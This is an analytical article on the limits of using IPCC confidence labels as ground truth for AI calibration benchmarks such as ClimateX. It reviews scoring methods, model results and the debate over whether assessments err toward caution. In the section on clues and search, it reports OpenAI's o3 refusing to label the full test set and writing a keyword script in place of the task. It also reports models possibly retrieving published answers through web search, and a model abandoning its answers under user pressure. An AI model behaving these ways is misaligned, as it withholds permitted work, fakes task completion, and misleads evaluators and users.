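# Limits of scientific consensus reports as ground truth for evaluating AI calibration

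## Assessment reports, their confidence labels and what calibration means

In an assessment report, an appointed expert body reviews the published research on a subject and states what scientists know and how certain they are. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose authors attach a rating such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence" to many of their findings. Some researchers use these ratings to test AI systems by taking a sentence from a report, removing the rating, and asking a language model to supply it.

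Suppose the report rates a statement "medium" confidence and the model answers "high". *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), a test of this kind with 8,094 IPCC sentences, counts such an answer as overconfident by one class. The report's printed rating serves as the reference label, or ground truth, which is the answer a benchmark (a standard test) treats as correct. The model may not have made a mistake, even though its answer differs from that label.

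If the question is only which word the IPCC printed, the model got it wrong. People tend to conclude from this that the model is overconfident, but whether that follows depends on how the IPCC chose the label and what "medium" means in its reports.

### The IPCC and its reports

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It currently has 195 member governments. *Introduction to IPCC processes* (Ürge-Vorsatz, 2026), a vice-chair's slides for newcomers, describes the panel's job as "Assessing, not just reviewing (and we do not conduct research)". IPCC authors read published research, weigh it, and write down what they think it supports.

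Of the three working groups, Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways of limiting the change. The First Assessment came out in 1990, the Second in 1995, the Third in 2001, the Fourth in 2007, the Fifth in 2013–14 and the Sixth in 2021–23. For the Sixth, Working Group I alone had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 papers and received more than 78,000 review comments.

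An IPCC report takes three to four years, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing that a workshop committee wrote and the panel has not endorsed. The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, then prepare a final one. Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors assign the confidence ratings using their own judgement.

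The IPCC began its seventh cycle in July 2023, and the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the new Working Group I report between August and October 2026. Governments have not agreed when the finished reports should appear. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four schedules that were under consideration in October. Across the four, the earliest date for the first report is April 2028, and the latest date for the last is July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the panel settled its budget for 2027 and postponed its decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore the following March. A benchmark that uses labels from full IPCC assessments will therefore have to rely on the Sixth or an older one for some time. The three main volumes of the Sixth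 date from 2021 and 2022, and a recent model may have learned from studies published too late to be assessed in them.

### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives official definitions for the IPCC's rating words on two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood.

A confidence level expresses how well founded the authors think a finding is. The five levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose one, the authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade the agreement as low, medium or high. The two grades make a grid of nine boxes, and confidence rises toward the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement. The instructions give no formula for getting from a box to a level, so two author teams could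 both follow them, start from the same box and choose different levels.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and they allow authors to state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, with no rating. The published labels therefore cover only a selected subset of findings, as does any benchmark built from them. In the same document, they write that "Confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically", but how far authors and readers can or do follow this instruction is disputed.

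Likelihood terms do have numbers:

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add three terms from the Fourth Assessment where they fit: extremely likely (95–100%), more likely than not (above 50%) and extremely unlikely (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" extends to 100%. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so calling a 65% chance "likely" would not be a mistake.

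Some IPCC sentences use both scales. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors about one of them. It concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. The sentence states that it "remains very unlikely that the AMOC … will undergo an abrupt transition or collapse" in the twenty-first century for the scenarios considered, and labels this "(high confidence)". "Very unlikely" means that the chance of a collapse is 10% or less. "High confidence" means that the report's authors judge the evidence behind that estimate to be good and see broad agreement about it.

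Most findings have only one of the two ratings, and which one depends on how much the authors can quantify. Under the guidance, if they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they should give a confidence level where possible. If they can work out a probability, they should give that instead. Their confidence should then already be high or very high, and they need not state it. A finding labelled only "medium confidence" is usually one for which the authors had no probability to give. This matters for tests of calibration because *ClimateX* collects these confidence labels.

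Earlier assessments were less uniform. Jessica O'Reilly's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's *Part IV* (2022) traces how the rules developed. In the First Assessment, only Working Group I used formal uncertainty language. Common guidance first came with the Third, though only two of the three groups adopted it, and in the Fourth each group could choose among several approaches. The Fifth and Sixth followed the 2010 note. The same word in a 2007 report and a 2021 report may therefore rest on different rules, which is a reason not to pool labels across assessments without checking.

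The Seventh Assessment appears to be keeping the 2010 rules, as the IPCC briefing of February 2026 still cites the 2010 note as the guidance for authors. There has been pressure to revise it for years. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) pointed out that the framework had stayed the same for a decade despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026) criticised confidence statements for often relying on expert judgement instead of a repeatable process. It proposed an updated method for research on how well past climate policies worked, with ratings that draw on systematic reviews, which follow a fixed procedure for finding and judging studies. This method is a proposal from researchers, not IPCC guidance.

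### Calibration and label agreement

The IPCC calls its vocabulary "calibrated language", by which it means that each term has an agreed definition. In statistics and in the testing of AI the word has another sense. There, calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. Take 100 claims, and a forecaster who gives each of them a 70% chance. If about 70 prove true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if 90 do, underconfident. In symbols, for every probability *p* that the forecaster uses,

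P(claim is true | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

One claim cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because claims given a 70% chance should still fail three times in ten. If 100 such claims are independent, the number that prove true has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so any count from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable. Claims about the climate are often not independent. If the planet warms faster than expected, many projections can fail together, so 100 of them provide much less evidence about calibration than 100 independent claims would.

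Someone also has to find out which claims were true. For the AMOC sentence, that could mean waiting until 2100, and a single outcome would still be weak evidence about whether 10% was the right ceiling.

Label agreement measures how often a model reproduces the reference label. Anyone with the report and the model's answers can compute it today, without waiting for research to settle the findings. But it is a different quantity from calibration. Suppose a report labels 100 findings "medium". Model A answers "medium" every time and, when asked for a number, gives 60%. Model B answers "high" every time and gives 85%. Years later, research settles all 100 findings.

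| | Label agreement | Stated probability if 85 findings prove true | Stated probability if 60 findings prove true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 25 points too low | Correct |
| Model B | 0% | Correct | 25 points too high |

The label-agreement scores are the same in both futures, but a different model is better calibrated in each. Predicting which model that will be requires knowing how often findings rated "medium" turn out to be true, and the IPCC's definition of "medium" doesn't include that frequency. "Overconfidence" can therefore mean either more certainty than the outcomes justify or, in a test that uses only labels, a rating above the reference label.

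Likelihood terms would make a somewhat better standard because they have probability ranges. One could collect old findings that authors rated "likely" and check whether at least two thirds came true. But success rates of 70% and 98% would both fit the definition, so the check could detect severe overconfidence but would be poor at detecting underconfidence.

### What the mismatch could mean

The simplest explanation for the model's answer of "high" is that the model was wrong, having missed gaps or conflicts that the IPCC's authors found by reading the literature closely. The committee behind the IPCC briefing leans toward this explanation. It says that AI cannot assign confidence ratings, because the task requires human judgement and expert knowledge that may not yet be published, and that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. It also considers this a limit built into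 how such systems work, which gradual improvement will not remove. Disagreement with the labels is weak evidence for so strong a claim, because it can show only that particular models failed to reproduce particular ratings, and later models might do better.

The assessment could also be wrong. Some critics think expert bodies are prone to assessment caution, a tendency to state less, or less surely, than the evidence supports. If this finding was stated too cautiously, "high" was the better answer and the benchmark marked it wrong. A label can also go out of date even if it was justified when written. Assessments can be overconfident too. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates can stay too close to old ones. The benchmark would give full marks to a model that reproduced an overconfident label.

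The model and the report could also both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose only three studies exist on a question, all careful and all with the same result. The authors see limited evidence and high agreement, and choose "medium". The model rates how likely the claim is to be true, and answers "high". Later measurements could confirm the claim, and "medium" would still have been a fair description of the evidence available to the authors.

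## The case for scoring AI systems against assessment reports

People now ask chatbots about the climate, and these chatbots were trained in large part on web pages of very uneven quality. If a chatbot presents a tentative finding as settled, a reader with no training in the field is unlikely to notice. Researchers test models against IPCC ratings to catch this kind of error.

Supporters of scoring AI systems against the reports' confidence labels first point to who chose them. Specialists who know the literature assign each label on a shared scale, and outside reviewers check their drafts. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) describes the result as confidence "measured as objectively as possible". *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) calls the evidence and ratings in the Sixth Assessment a "gold-standard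 dataset".

The labels are also plentiful and free, unlike new expert judgement. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of written answers to climate questions, needed six senior academics, 40 younger researchers and 17 volunteers to produce and check marking guides for roughly 180 questions. Even then, the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. The younger researchers ranked them last of five sets, while the senior academics, who judged a smaller sample, ranked them second.

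For many findings, it is hard to name a better standard than an assessment report. One sentence in the *ClimateX* test set projects sea level rise over the next 2,000 years at different levels of warming, and the IPCC gives it low confidence. Nobody can wait for the outcome to score a model on that projection. Defenders of the labels would say that careful expert judgement is the best reference available for such a question, and that refusing to use it means not testing models on long-range science at all.

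A more modest version of the argument needs only the order of the confidence labels, so "medium" doesn't have to stand for any particular probability. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, expect a calibrated model to be more confident in claims that experts rated "very high" than in claims they rated "medium". This version is the easiest to defend, because a model should at least be able to tell the IPCC's best-supported findings from its weakest ones.

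### How *ClimateX* works

Lacombe and colleagues built *ClimateX* from the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment. A program extracted the text, split it into sentences, and kept each complete sentence that ended with a confidence label in brackets. The test set has 300 of the 8,094 sentences: 50 rated low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. The other 7,794 are available for training models on the task.

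The researchers then cleaned the test sentences by hand. According to *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, the dataset's public description, they split 19 sentences that contained several findings with conflicting ratings, added context to 23, and replaced five that made no sense outside their paragraph. They also cut opening words such as "However" from 29 sentences, in case these revealed the rating.

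The model receives a sentence without its confidence label. One example states that carbon dioxide and methane have risen since 1750 by far more than they varied naturally over at least 800,000 years. The prompt explains that climate scientists have rated the statement based on evidence and agreement, and includes the question "What is their confidence level?" The model can choose low, medium, high or very high, or reply that it doesn't know. In some runs, it first receives four solved examples, one for each label.

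That question tests whether the model can predict a rating that other people gave. The answer doesn't include the model's own confidence that the statement is true. The model might assign a finding a probability close to 1 and still correctly predict that the IPCC called it "medium".

For scoring, low counts as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3. Let *m*₀, *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the model's average answer on the sentences with each of those labels. Two numbers then summarise its performance:

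bias = (*m*₀ + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃)/4 − 1.5

slope = (−1.5*m*₀ − 0.5*m*₁ + 0.5*m*₂ + 1.5*m*₃)/5

Bias is how far the model's answers are above or below the labels on average. Slope is how much the model's average answer rises when the label rises by one step. A perfect model has a bias of 0 and a slope of 1, and random guessing gives a slope of 0. In 2023, GPT-4, given four examples, had average answers of 1.06, 1.41, 1.88 and 1.98 for the four labels from lowest to highest, which gives a bias of +0.08 and a slope of 0.32.

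### Results from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL. GPT-4 did best, with 47% of labels correct, compared with 36% for three volunteers who had college degrees but no scientific training. To check that the models were not answering at random, the team also had them rate ordinary factual claims on the same scale. GPT-4 rated true claims 1.9 on average and false ones 0.3.

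The follow-up by Lacombe and colleagues covered newer models, which are now also out of date. It also included RoBERTa-Large, a small language model that the team trained on the *ClimateX* training sentences.

| Method | Labels correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "medium", or always "high" | 33.3% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| Keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 with four examples (2023) | 47.0% |
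| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on *ClimateX* | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

The follow-up reports a marked improvement since 2023, but it measures this from GPT-3.5's 39.7%. The gain over GPT-4's best result from 2023 is 1.7 points, or five sentences out of 300. With so few sentences, a score near 48% has a margin of error of almost six points either way, so these two results are hard to tell apart. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested four OpenAI models up to GPT-4.5 on *ClimateX*, and the highest score was 51.33%.

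Chance also accounts for more of the agreement than the published statistics suggest. The follow-up reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, and sets chance agreement at 25% because there are four labels. The usual formula calculates chance agreement from how often each label and each answer occurs, which lowers the kappa for GPT-4's 2023 answers from 0.29 to 0.22.

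The follow-up's most surprising result was that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate with a little reasoning but not with a lot. The model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can limit their length in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Without these steps, it got 41.7% of the labels right. Limits of 64 to 192 tokens raised this to as much as 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model's average rating also rose, from 6% too high with no reasoning to 21.3% too high at 384 tokens.

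The team repeated the experiment with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and overrating rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning consistently harms calibration. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested one model and its accuracy on the climate test rose, fell and recovered. The study also measured agreement with labels. On 200 multiple-choice questions with known answers, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. The models and questions differ, so the two results may not conflict, but the 2025 result doesn't support a general rule that thinking longer makes models overconfident.

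Lu gave models 612 conclusions from the Sixth Assessment, each with the passage of evidence that leads up to it, and asked them to rate each conclusion low, medium or high. DeepSeek-R1 got 66% right, o3-mini 65% and GPT-4o 58%. To check whether the models were remembering the report, Lu then withheld the evidence and gave them only the conclusion and the section it came from. The scores fell to 57%, 58% and 41%.

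The drop shows that the evidence helped. But about 55% of the conclusions are labeled "high", so a program that always answered "high" would score about 55%. Without the evidence, the two reasoning models scored only slightly higher than that, and GPT-4o scored lower. They did much better than that program on a measure that gives each label equal weight, so they were not simply repeating "high". The IPCC's authors wrote both the evidence passages and the ratings, so their descriptions of the studies may hint at the ratings they had in mind.

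The newest test of this kind uses a different assessment. Koneru and colleagues took 770 claims from the two most recent US National Climate Assessments, which have similar confidence labels, and tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They score near misses more gently than distant ones, with the ranked probability score:

RPS = Σₖ (*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)², for *k* = 1 to 3

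The four labels are ordered. *P*ₖ is the total probability the model assigns to the first *k* labels, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the reference label is among them and 0 if it isn't. A model that assigns all its probability to one label gets a penalty of 1 if that label is one step from the reference label and 3 if it is three steps away. This penalty fits the modest argument from order much better than counting exact matches does.

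Exact-match scores can mislead badly here. Experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so always answering "high" would score 53.9%. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model in the test, scored 54.2% from the claim alone, while the much larger Mistral-7B scored 52.9%. The study's results on user disagreement are more informative. After the user said that several researchers thought the evidence pointed to a very different rating, Mistral-7B's score dropped to 4.3%. Supplying the assessment's evidence and its explanation of the rating raised the score only to 58.6%. This is a good use of labels because it shows how easily a user can talk a model out of a position, which is worth knowing even if some of the labels are wrong.

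No one appears to have published a test of late-2026 frontier models against IPCC labels. The closest evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, where some models are underconfident and others overconfident. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite records, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 79% of the time when it gave a confidence below 0.7, so it was underconfident on those answers. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly overconfident. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in most of its runs and was right in 84.9% of them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found the same split when models had to name a text's author. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. Today's models therefore can't be assumed to share the overconfidence that the *ClimateX* studies describe.

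### The finding of overconfidence

The main finding of both *ClimateX* studies is that models overrate statements labelled "low" and "medium". Lacombe and colleagues found this in all three models they tested in 2023. This seems like a specific and worrying fault, because readers most need a warning about these statements.

Someone who knows nothing about the climate might always answer 1.5, the middle of the scale. Their answers would be 1.5 steps too high on "low" statements, half a step too high on "medium", half a step too low on "high" and 1.5 steps too low on "very high", for an overall bias of zero. They would seem overconfident to anyone who looked only at the first two groups and underconfident to anyone who looked only at the last two, when their real problem is that they can't tell the statements apart.

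The table shows how far each set of average answers is above or below the label. The 2023 figures are for models shown four examples.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | +1.06 | +0.41 | −0.12 | −1.02 | +0.08 |
| Three non-experts | +1.46 | +0.50 | −0.11 | −1.12 | +0.18 |
| Command-XL | +1.82 | +1.00 | +0.36 | −0.45 | +0.68 |

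GPT-4's results look a lot like those of a cautious guesser who avoids the ends of the scale. It overrated "low" statements by about one step and underrated "very high" ones by about one step, giving the latter an average of 1.98, which is "high". Counts derived from the published precision and recall figures show that it rated 131 of the 300 sentences "medium" and 139 "high", leaving only 30 for the two ends of the scale. It rated six sentences "low", although 50 had that label. Its ratings did track the labels to some extent, with a slope of 0.32, about twice the non-experts' 0.17.

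Command-XL, by contrast, gave answers that were too high for three of the four labels, and its bias was more than two-thirds of a step, so it can fairly be called overconfident, at least relative to the labels.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies of human judgement and showed that the same data can make people look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the analyst groups them. The same is true of GPT-4's answers. When the sentences are grouped by label, GPT-4 underrates the "very high" ones. When they are grouped by GPT-4's answer, it overrates the ones it called "very high", since 15 of those 24 had a lower label. The *ClimateX* headline result groups sentences by label, whereas calibration in the statistical sense groups claims by stated confidence.

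The ends of the scale add to the effect. A sentence labelled "low" has a score of 0, the lowest possible, so every mistake on it counts as overconfidence. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) showed that random error near the ends of a scale can by itself make people appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the researchers corrected for this and a related statistical artefact in a large set of quiz studies, the pattern almost disappeared.

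The overall bias remains, and it was positive for nearly all the models in the 2025 follow-up, from a small +0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.44 for Llama 3 70B. Part of this may come from the mix of test sentences. Their average label is exactly 1.5, while "high" is the most common rating in Lu's collection and among the claims that Koneru and colleagues used, where the average is close to 2. A model that had learned the usual ratings in assessment reports, and defaulted to them when uncertain, would rate the *ClimateX* sentences too high on average. The bias does measure disagreement with these 300 labels, but it could reflect a sensible guess about IPCC reports as much as overconfidence about the climate.

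### Clues, memory and search

A model can also get the label right for reasons that have little to do with weighing evidence. The clearest example is OpenAI's o3, which refused to label all 300 sentences and, after repeated requests, wrote a short program that searched for keywords. The program labeled sentences with "very likely" as high confidence, "suggest" as medium and "unlikely" as low. It had no representation of the climate, but it got 40.7% of the labels right, more than the human volunteers did.

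IPCC authors are supposed to reserve probabilities for their more confident findings, so a phrase like "very likely" is a clue to the rating. Cleaning the test sentences removed words like "However" but left the likelihood terms in. RoBERTa-Large probably benefited from such clues. It has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet after training on other IPCC sentences it beat every larger model tested without search in the follow-up. That training gave it a chance to learn how IPCC authors write, as well as climate science. The dataset's description includes a warning that models may pick up on the language of the statements.

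Recall of the reports is harder to separate from knowledge of the science. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the Working Group I report came out but before the other two did. With four examples, its slope was 0.44 on the first report and 0.19 on the later ones. Lacombe and colleagues think this strongly suggests recall, though they note that the reports cover different subjects and the models' training data may have covered some more than others. More recent models could have been trained on all three reports, including the labels. Yet without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than half the labels right, so it could not recall most of them.

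With search, accuracy jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models understand scientific claims well once they have the right evidence, and *Think with Moderation*, an abstract of the same work, states that search essentially solves the task. A simpler explanation is that the models looked up the answers, since the IPCC's reports and the *ClimateX* dataset, including its answers, are online. A search for the exact sentence could bring up the page where the label follows it in brackets, and the follow-up describes no step to block such pages. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in AI research agents, whose searches can inflate their scores on public medical benchmarks.

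Lu's results make the simpler explanation more likely. The models Lu tested were given the IPCC's own account of the evidence and only three labels to choose from, and the best score was 66%. It would be surprising if evidence gathered from the web allowed a model of the same period to reach 89% with four labels. Some of the gain may come from real evidence, but a fair test would have to block access to the reports and the dataset.

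### Missing labels and missing experts

*ClimateX* has no statements with the IPCC's fifth rating, "very low", because the extraction found no sentence that ended with it. *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements* explains that almost no such statement survives the review process. Lu dropped both "very low" and "very high" because there were too few examples of each. Only 13 of the 770 claims that Koneru and colleagues used are rated "low". These tests can therefore show fairly well whether a model separates good findings from very good ones. They reveal much less about whether it recognises claims that deserve almost no confidence, and chatbot users will often ask about such claims.

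Climate scientists have also not been scored on the task. The human baseline comes from three non-experts, and the follow-up acknowledges that it may be biased because the volunteers did the task while the team was still finalising the test set. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even specialists might do poorly because the reports cover so many fields, and they suggest testing IPCC authors. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether a score of 50% is good. If scientists who had not worked on a chapter could match only 60% of its labels from the sentences alone, the best models of 2025 were already close to the practical limit, but if scientists could match 90%, those models were doing badly.

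The last caveat is that the labels can change. Lacombe and colleagues call them "inherently a moving target" and propose studying how the ratings change as new research appears. Following the same findings through successive assessments would show how fast their ratings change and whether they tend to move in one direction.

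## The case that assessments err on the side of caution

If assessments tend to understate what the evidence supports, a benchmark based on them will sometimes mark a model down for good judgement. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues make the best-known argument that they do in *Climate change prediction* (2013), calling the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, and therefore ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a mild one. Critics had spent two decades accusing climate science of exaggeration, but Brysse and colleagues concluded that any bias was towards understatement.

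### Three meanings of "conservative"

By caution, Brysse and colleagues mean erring toward the less alarming prediction. That can happen in different ways, with different consequences for a confidence label. Suppose a report's authors project that sea level will rise by 20 to 60 cm, give 40 cm as their best estimate, and rate the projection "medium confidence". They could have been too conservative in any of these ways:

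- **A low central estimate:** the evidence pointed to 55 cm, not 40.
- **A narrow range:** the evidence allowed for a rise of a metre, but the range stops at 60 cm.
- **A low confidence level:** the numbers were fine, but the evidence behind them deserved "high".

Only a confidence level that was set too low would mean that a model answering "high" was right. If the projected range left out bad outcomes, the projection was less likely to come true than the report implied, and "low" might have been the better rating. The report would then have understated the danger while overstating confidence in its numbers.

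A statement based on a central estimate that is too low can still be true, depending on its wording. If the sea rises by 80 cm, "a rise of 20 to 60 cm" is false, but "a rise of at least 20 cm" is true. Evidence that the IPCC projected too little change therefore can't show, by itself, that its confidence labels are too low.

### Why scientists might avoid drama

The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), which suggested that reticence was keeping scientists from communicating the threat of a large rise in sea level. A commentary on BioEd Online noted that his outspokenness dismayed some colleagues, who thought he was impatient with the caution that science requires.

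Hansen attributed the reticence partly to a wish to avoid being wrong. Brysse and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because an estimate can be wrong in either direction. They think scientists especially fear raising a false alarm, and they describe what happened to NASA when it raised one.

In January 1992, a NASA research mission found unusually high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of coming ozone loss, high above the Arctic. The agency warned that an ozone hole like the Antarctic one could open there in spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press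 release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did open in the winter of 2010–11, after a long spell of extreme cold in the stratosphere.

This story about a press release shows how a false alarm can make an agency more careful, and Brysse and colleagues use interviews to connect it with assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". He also suggested that scientists' own best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the Second and Third Assessments, said every IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought industry attacks on Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter attributing warming to human activity, had made later authors more careful.

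These interviews are the paper's most direct evidence of reticence, because they describe a gap between what scientists believed and what they published. But they are the recollections of two people, both from ozone research.

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, put more weight on outside pressure. If well-funded critics attack alarming results and leave reassuring ones alone, the reassuring ones will survive more easily, even if every scientist involved tries to be fair. They take the idea from a study of logging on US public land, where industry challenged research that called for less logging and the accepted estimates of sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later work could support.

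Brysse and colleagues accept that such pressure matters but doubt that it is the main cause, since IPCC authors come from many countries and the attacks were worst in the United States. They cite the dispute over whether a meteorite impact killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had a stake. Many geologists resisted the idea, and one opponent wrote that it was more satisfying to look for causes among familiar phenomena. But the impact theory was new as well as dramatic. Scientists ask for strong evidence before they accept any new claim, and that could explain the resistance just as well.

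Some projections could also be low because authors are slow to revise earlier estimates. If ice loss keeps speeding up and authors stay close to the last accepted figure, each new estimate will be too low, even if nobody is avoiding dramatic findings. Brysse and colleagues reject a similar explanation because estimates anchored to a norm should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. That is true only if the evidence isn't moving steadily in one direction.

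### The reviews of 2007 to 2009

Brysse and colleagues rely mainly on four reviews to show that projections have been too low. The earliest, *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007), checked the Third Assessment's projections against measurements. Satellites showed sea level rising by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm. The planet had warmed by 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range.

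The sea-level measurements followed the upper limit of the IPCC's range, so the central estimate was too low but the range was roughly accurate. Rahmstorf and colleagues also warned that the record was short and that natural variability could explain much of the gap.

That warning proved right for temperature. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, which used data up to 2010, put the warming trend at 0.17 to 0.19 °C per decade, close to the centre of the projections. Sea level was still rising by 3.3 mm a year, compared with the projected 1.9 mm. In 2013, Brysse and colleagues nonetheless cited the older temperature result as evidence of underestimation.

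Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. also covered earlier IPCC assessments in his letter to *Nature Geoscience*, *Climate predictions and observations* (Pielke, 2008), and quoted its main result in a blog post, *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences* (Pielke, 2008). Observed temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 range and the high end of the 2001 range. For sea level, the 1990 best estimate was too high and the 2001 estimate too low. The assessments therefore erred in both directions. Brysse and colleagues find a tendency toward underestimation in these results, but they consider only "the most recent three assessments", which excludes the 1990 assessment that had projected too much.

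On the blog RealClimate, where he posts under his first name, Rahmstorf objected that Pielke had compared the measurements with single lines and ignored the IPCC's uncertainty ranges (*Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2*; Stefan, 2008). A measurement of gravity as 9.81 m/s² supports a theory that predicts 9.84, give or take 0.05, but refutes one that predicts 9.84, give or take 0.01. If the theory gives no margin, the comparison means little. Rahmstorf also pointed out that the 1990 scenario included greenhouse gases but not aerosols, the airborne particles that cool the planet, so measurements of the real climate could not test it. Pielke replied that including the ranges would not have changed his conclusion. In a later update, *Global temperature trends and IPCC* (Pielke, 2013), he again found that observed temperatures were lower than projected.

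*Restructuring Federal Climate Research*, a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, states in its introduction that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative". For temperature and sea level, the committee relied on the 2007 comparison by Rahmstorf and colleagues. It also mentioned the retreat of Arctic sea ice and glaciers, and China's emissions, which a later inventory found were growing by 10 to 11% a year instead of 3 to 4%. The committee took these errors as a sign of how uncertain projections are, while Brysse and colleagues cite them to support the much stronger claim of systematic underestimation.

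*The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 survey of research since the Fourth Assessment, was the broadest review. As Brysse and colleagues report, it found that warming had matched the models, while Arctic summer ice was shrinking faster than expected and rainfall was increasing faster in already wet places. The surface ocean had taken up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations suggested. Sea level was rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected.

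That last figure comes from nearly the same satellite record that Rahmstorf and colleagues used. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but describe the survey as an independent analysis by a different group, although Rahmstorf was one of the survey's authors. Three of the four reviews therefore provide little more than one comparison on sea level. That comparison is good evidence that the Third Assessment's central estimate was too low, at least for the first years of the projection, but much weaker evidence that assessments in general err on the side of caution.

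### Upper limits for sea level

Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, tested the idea on a larger collection. They gathered 74 studies from 1983 to 2018 and, because the studies covered different periods, converted each projection to a rise per century:

adjusted rise = projected rise × 100 / (end year − start year)

Central estimates of sea-level rise stayed fairly consistent over the decades, but upper estimates varied widely. In studies published after the Fifth Assessment, the upper estimates ranged from 0.46 to 2.54 m. For high emissions, most of the upper estimates in the database were higher than the IPCC's.

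| Assessment | Projected rise by about 2100 | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31–1.10 m | Extremes across scenarios |
| Second | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across scenarios |
| Third | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across scenarios |
| Fourth | 0.18–0.59 m | 5–95% range across scenarios |
| Fifth | 0.26–0.82 m | "Likely" range (at least 66%) across scenarios |

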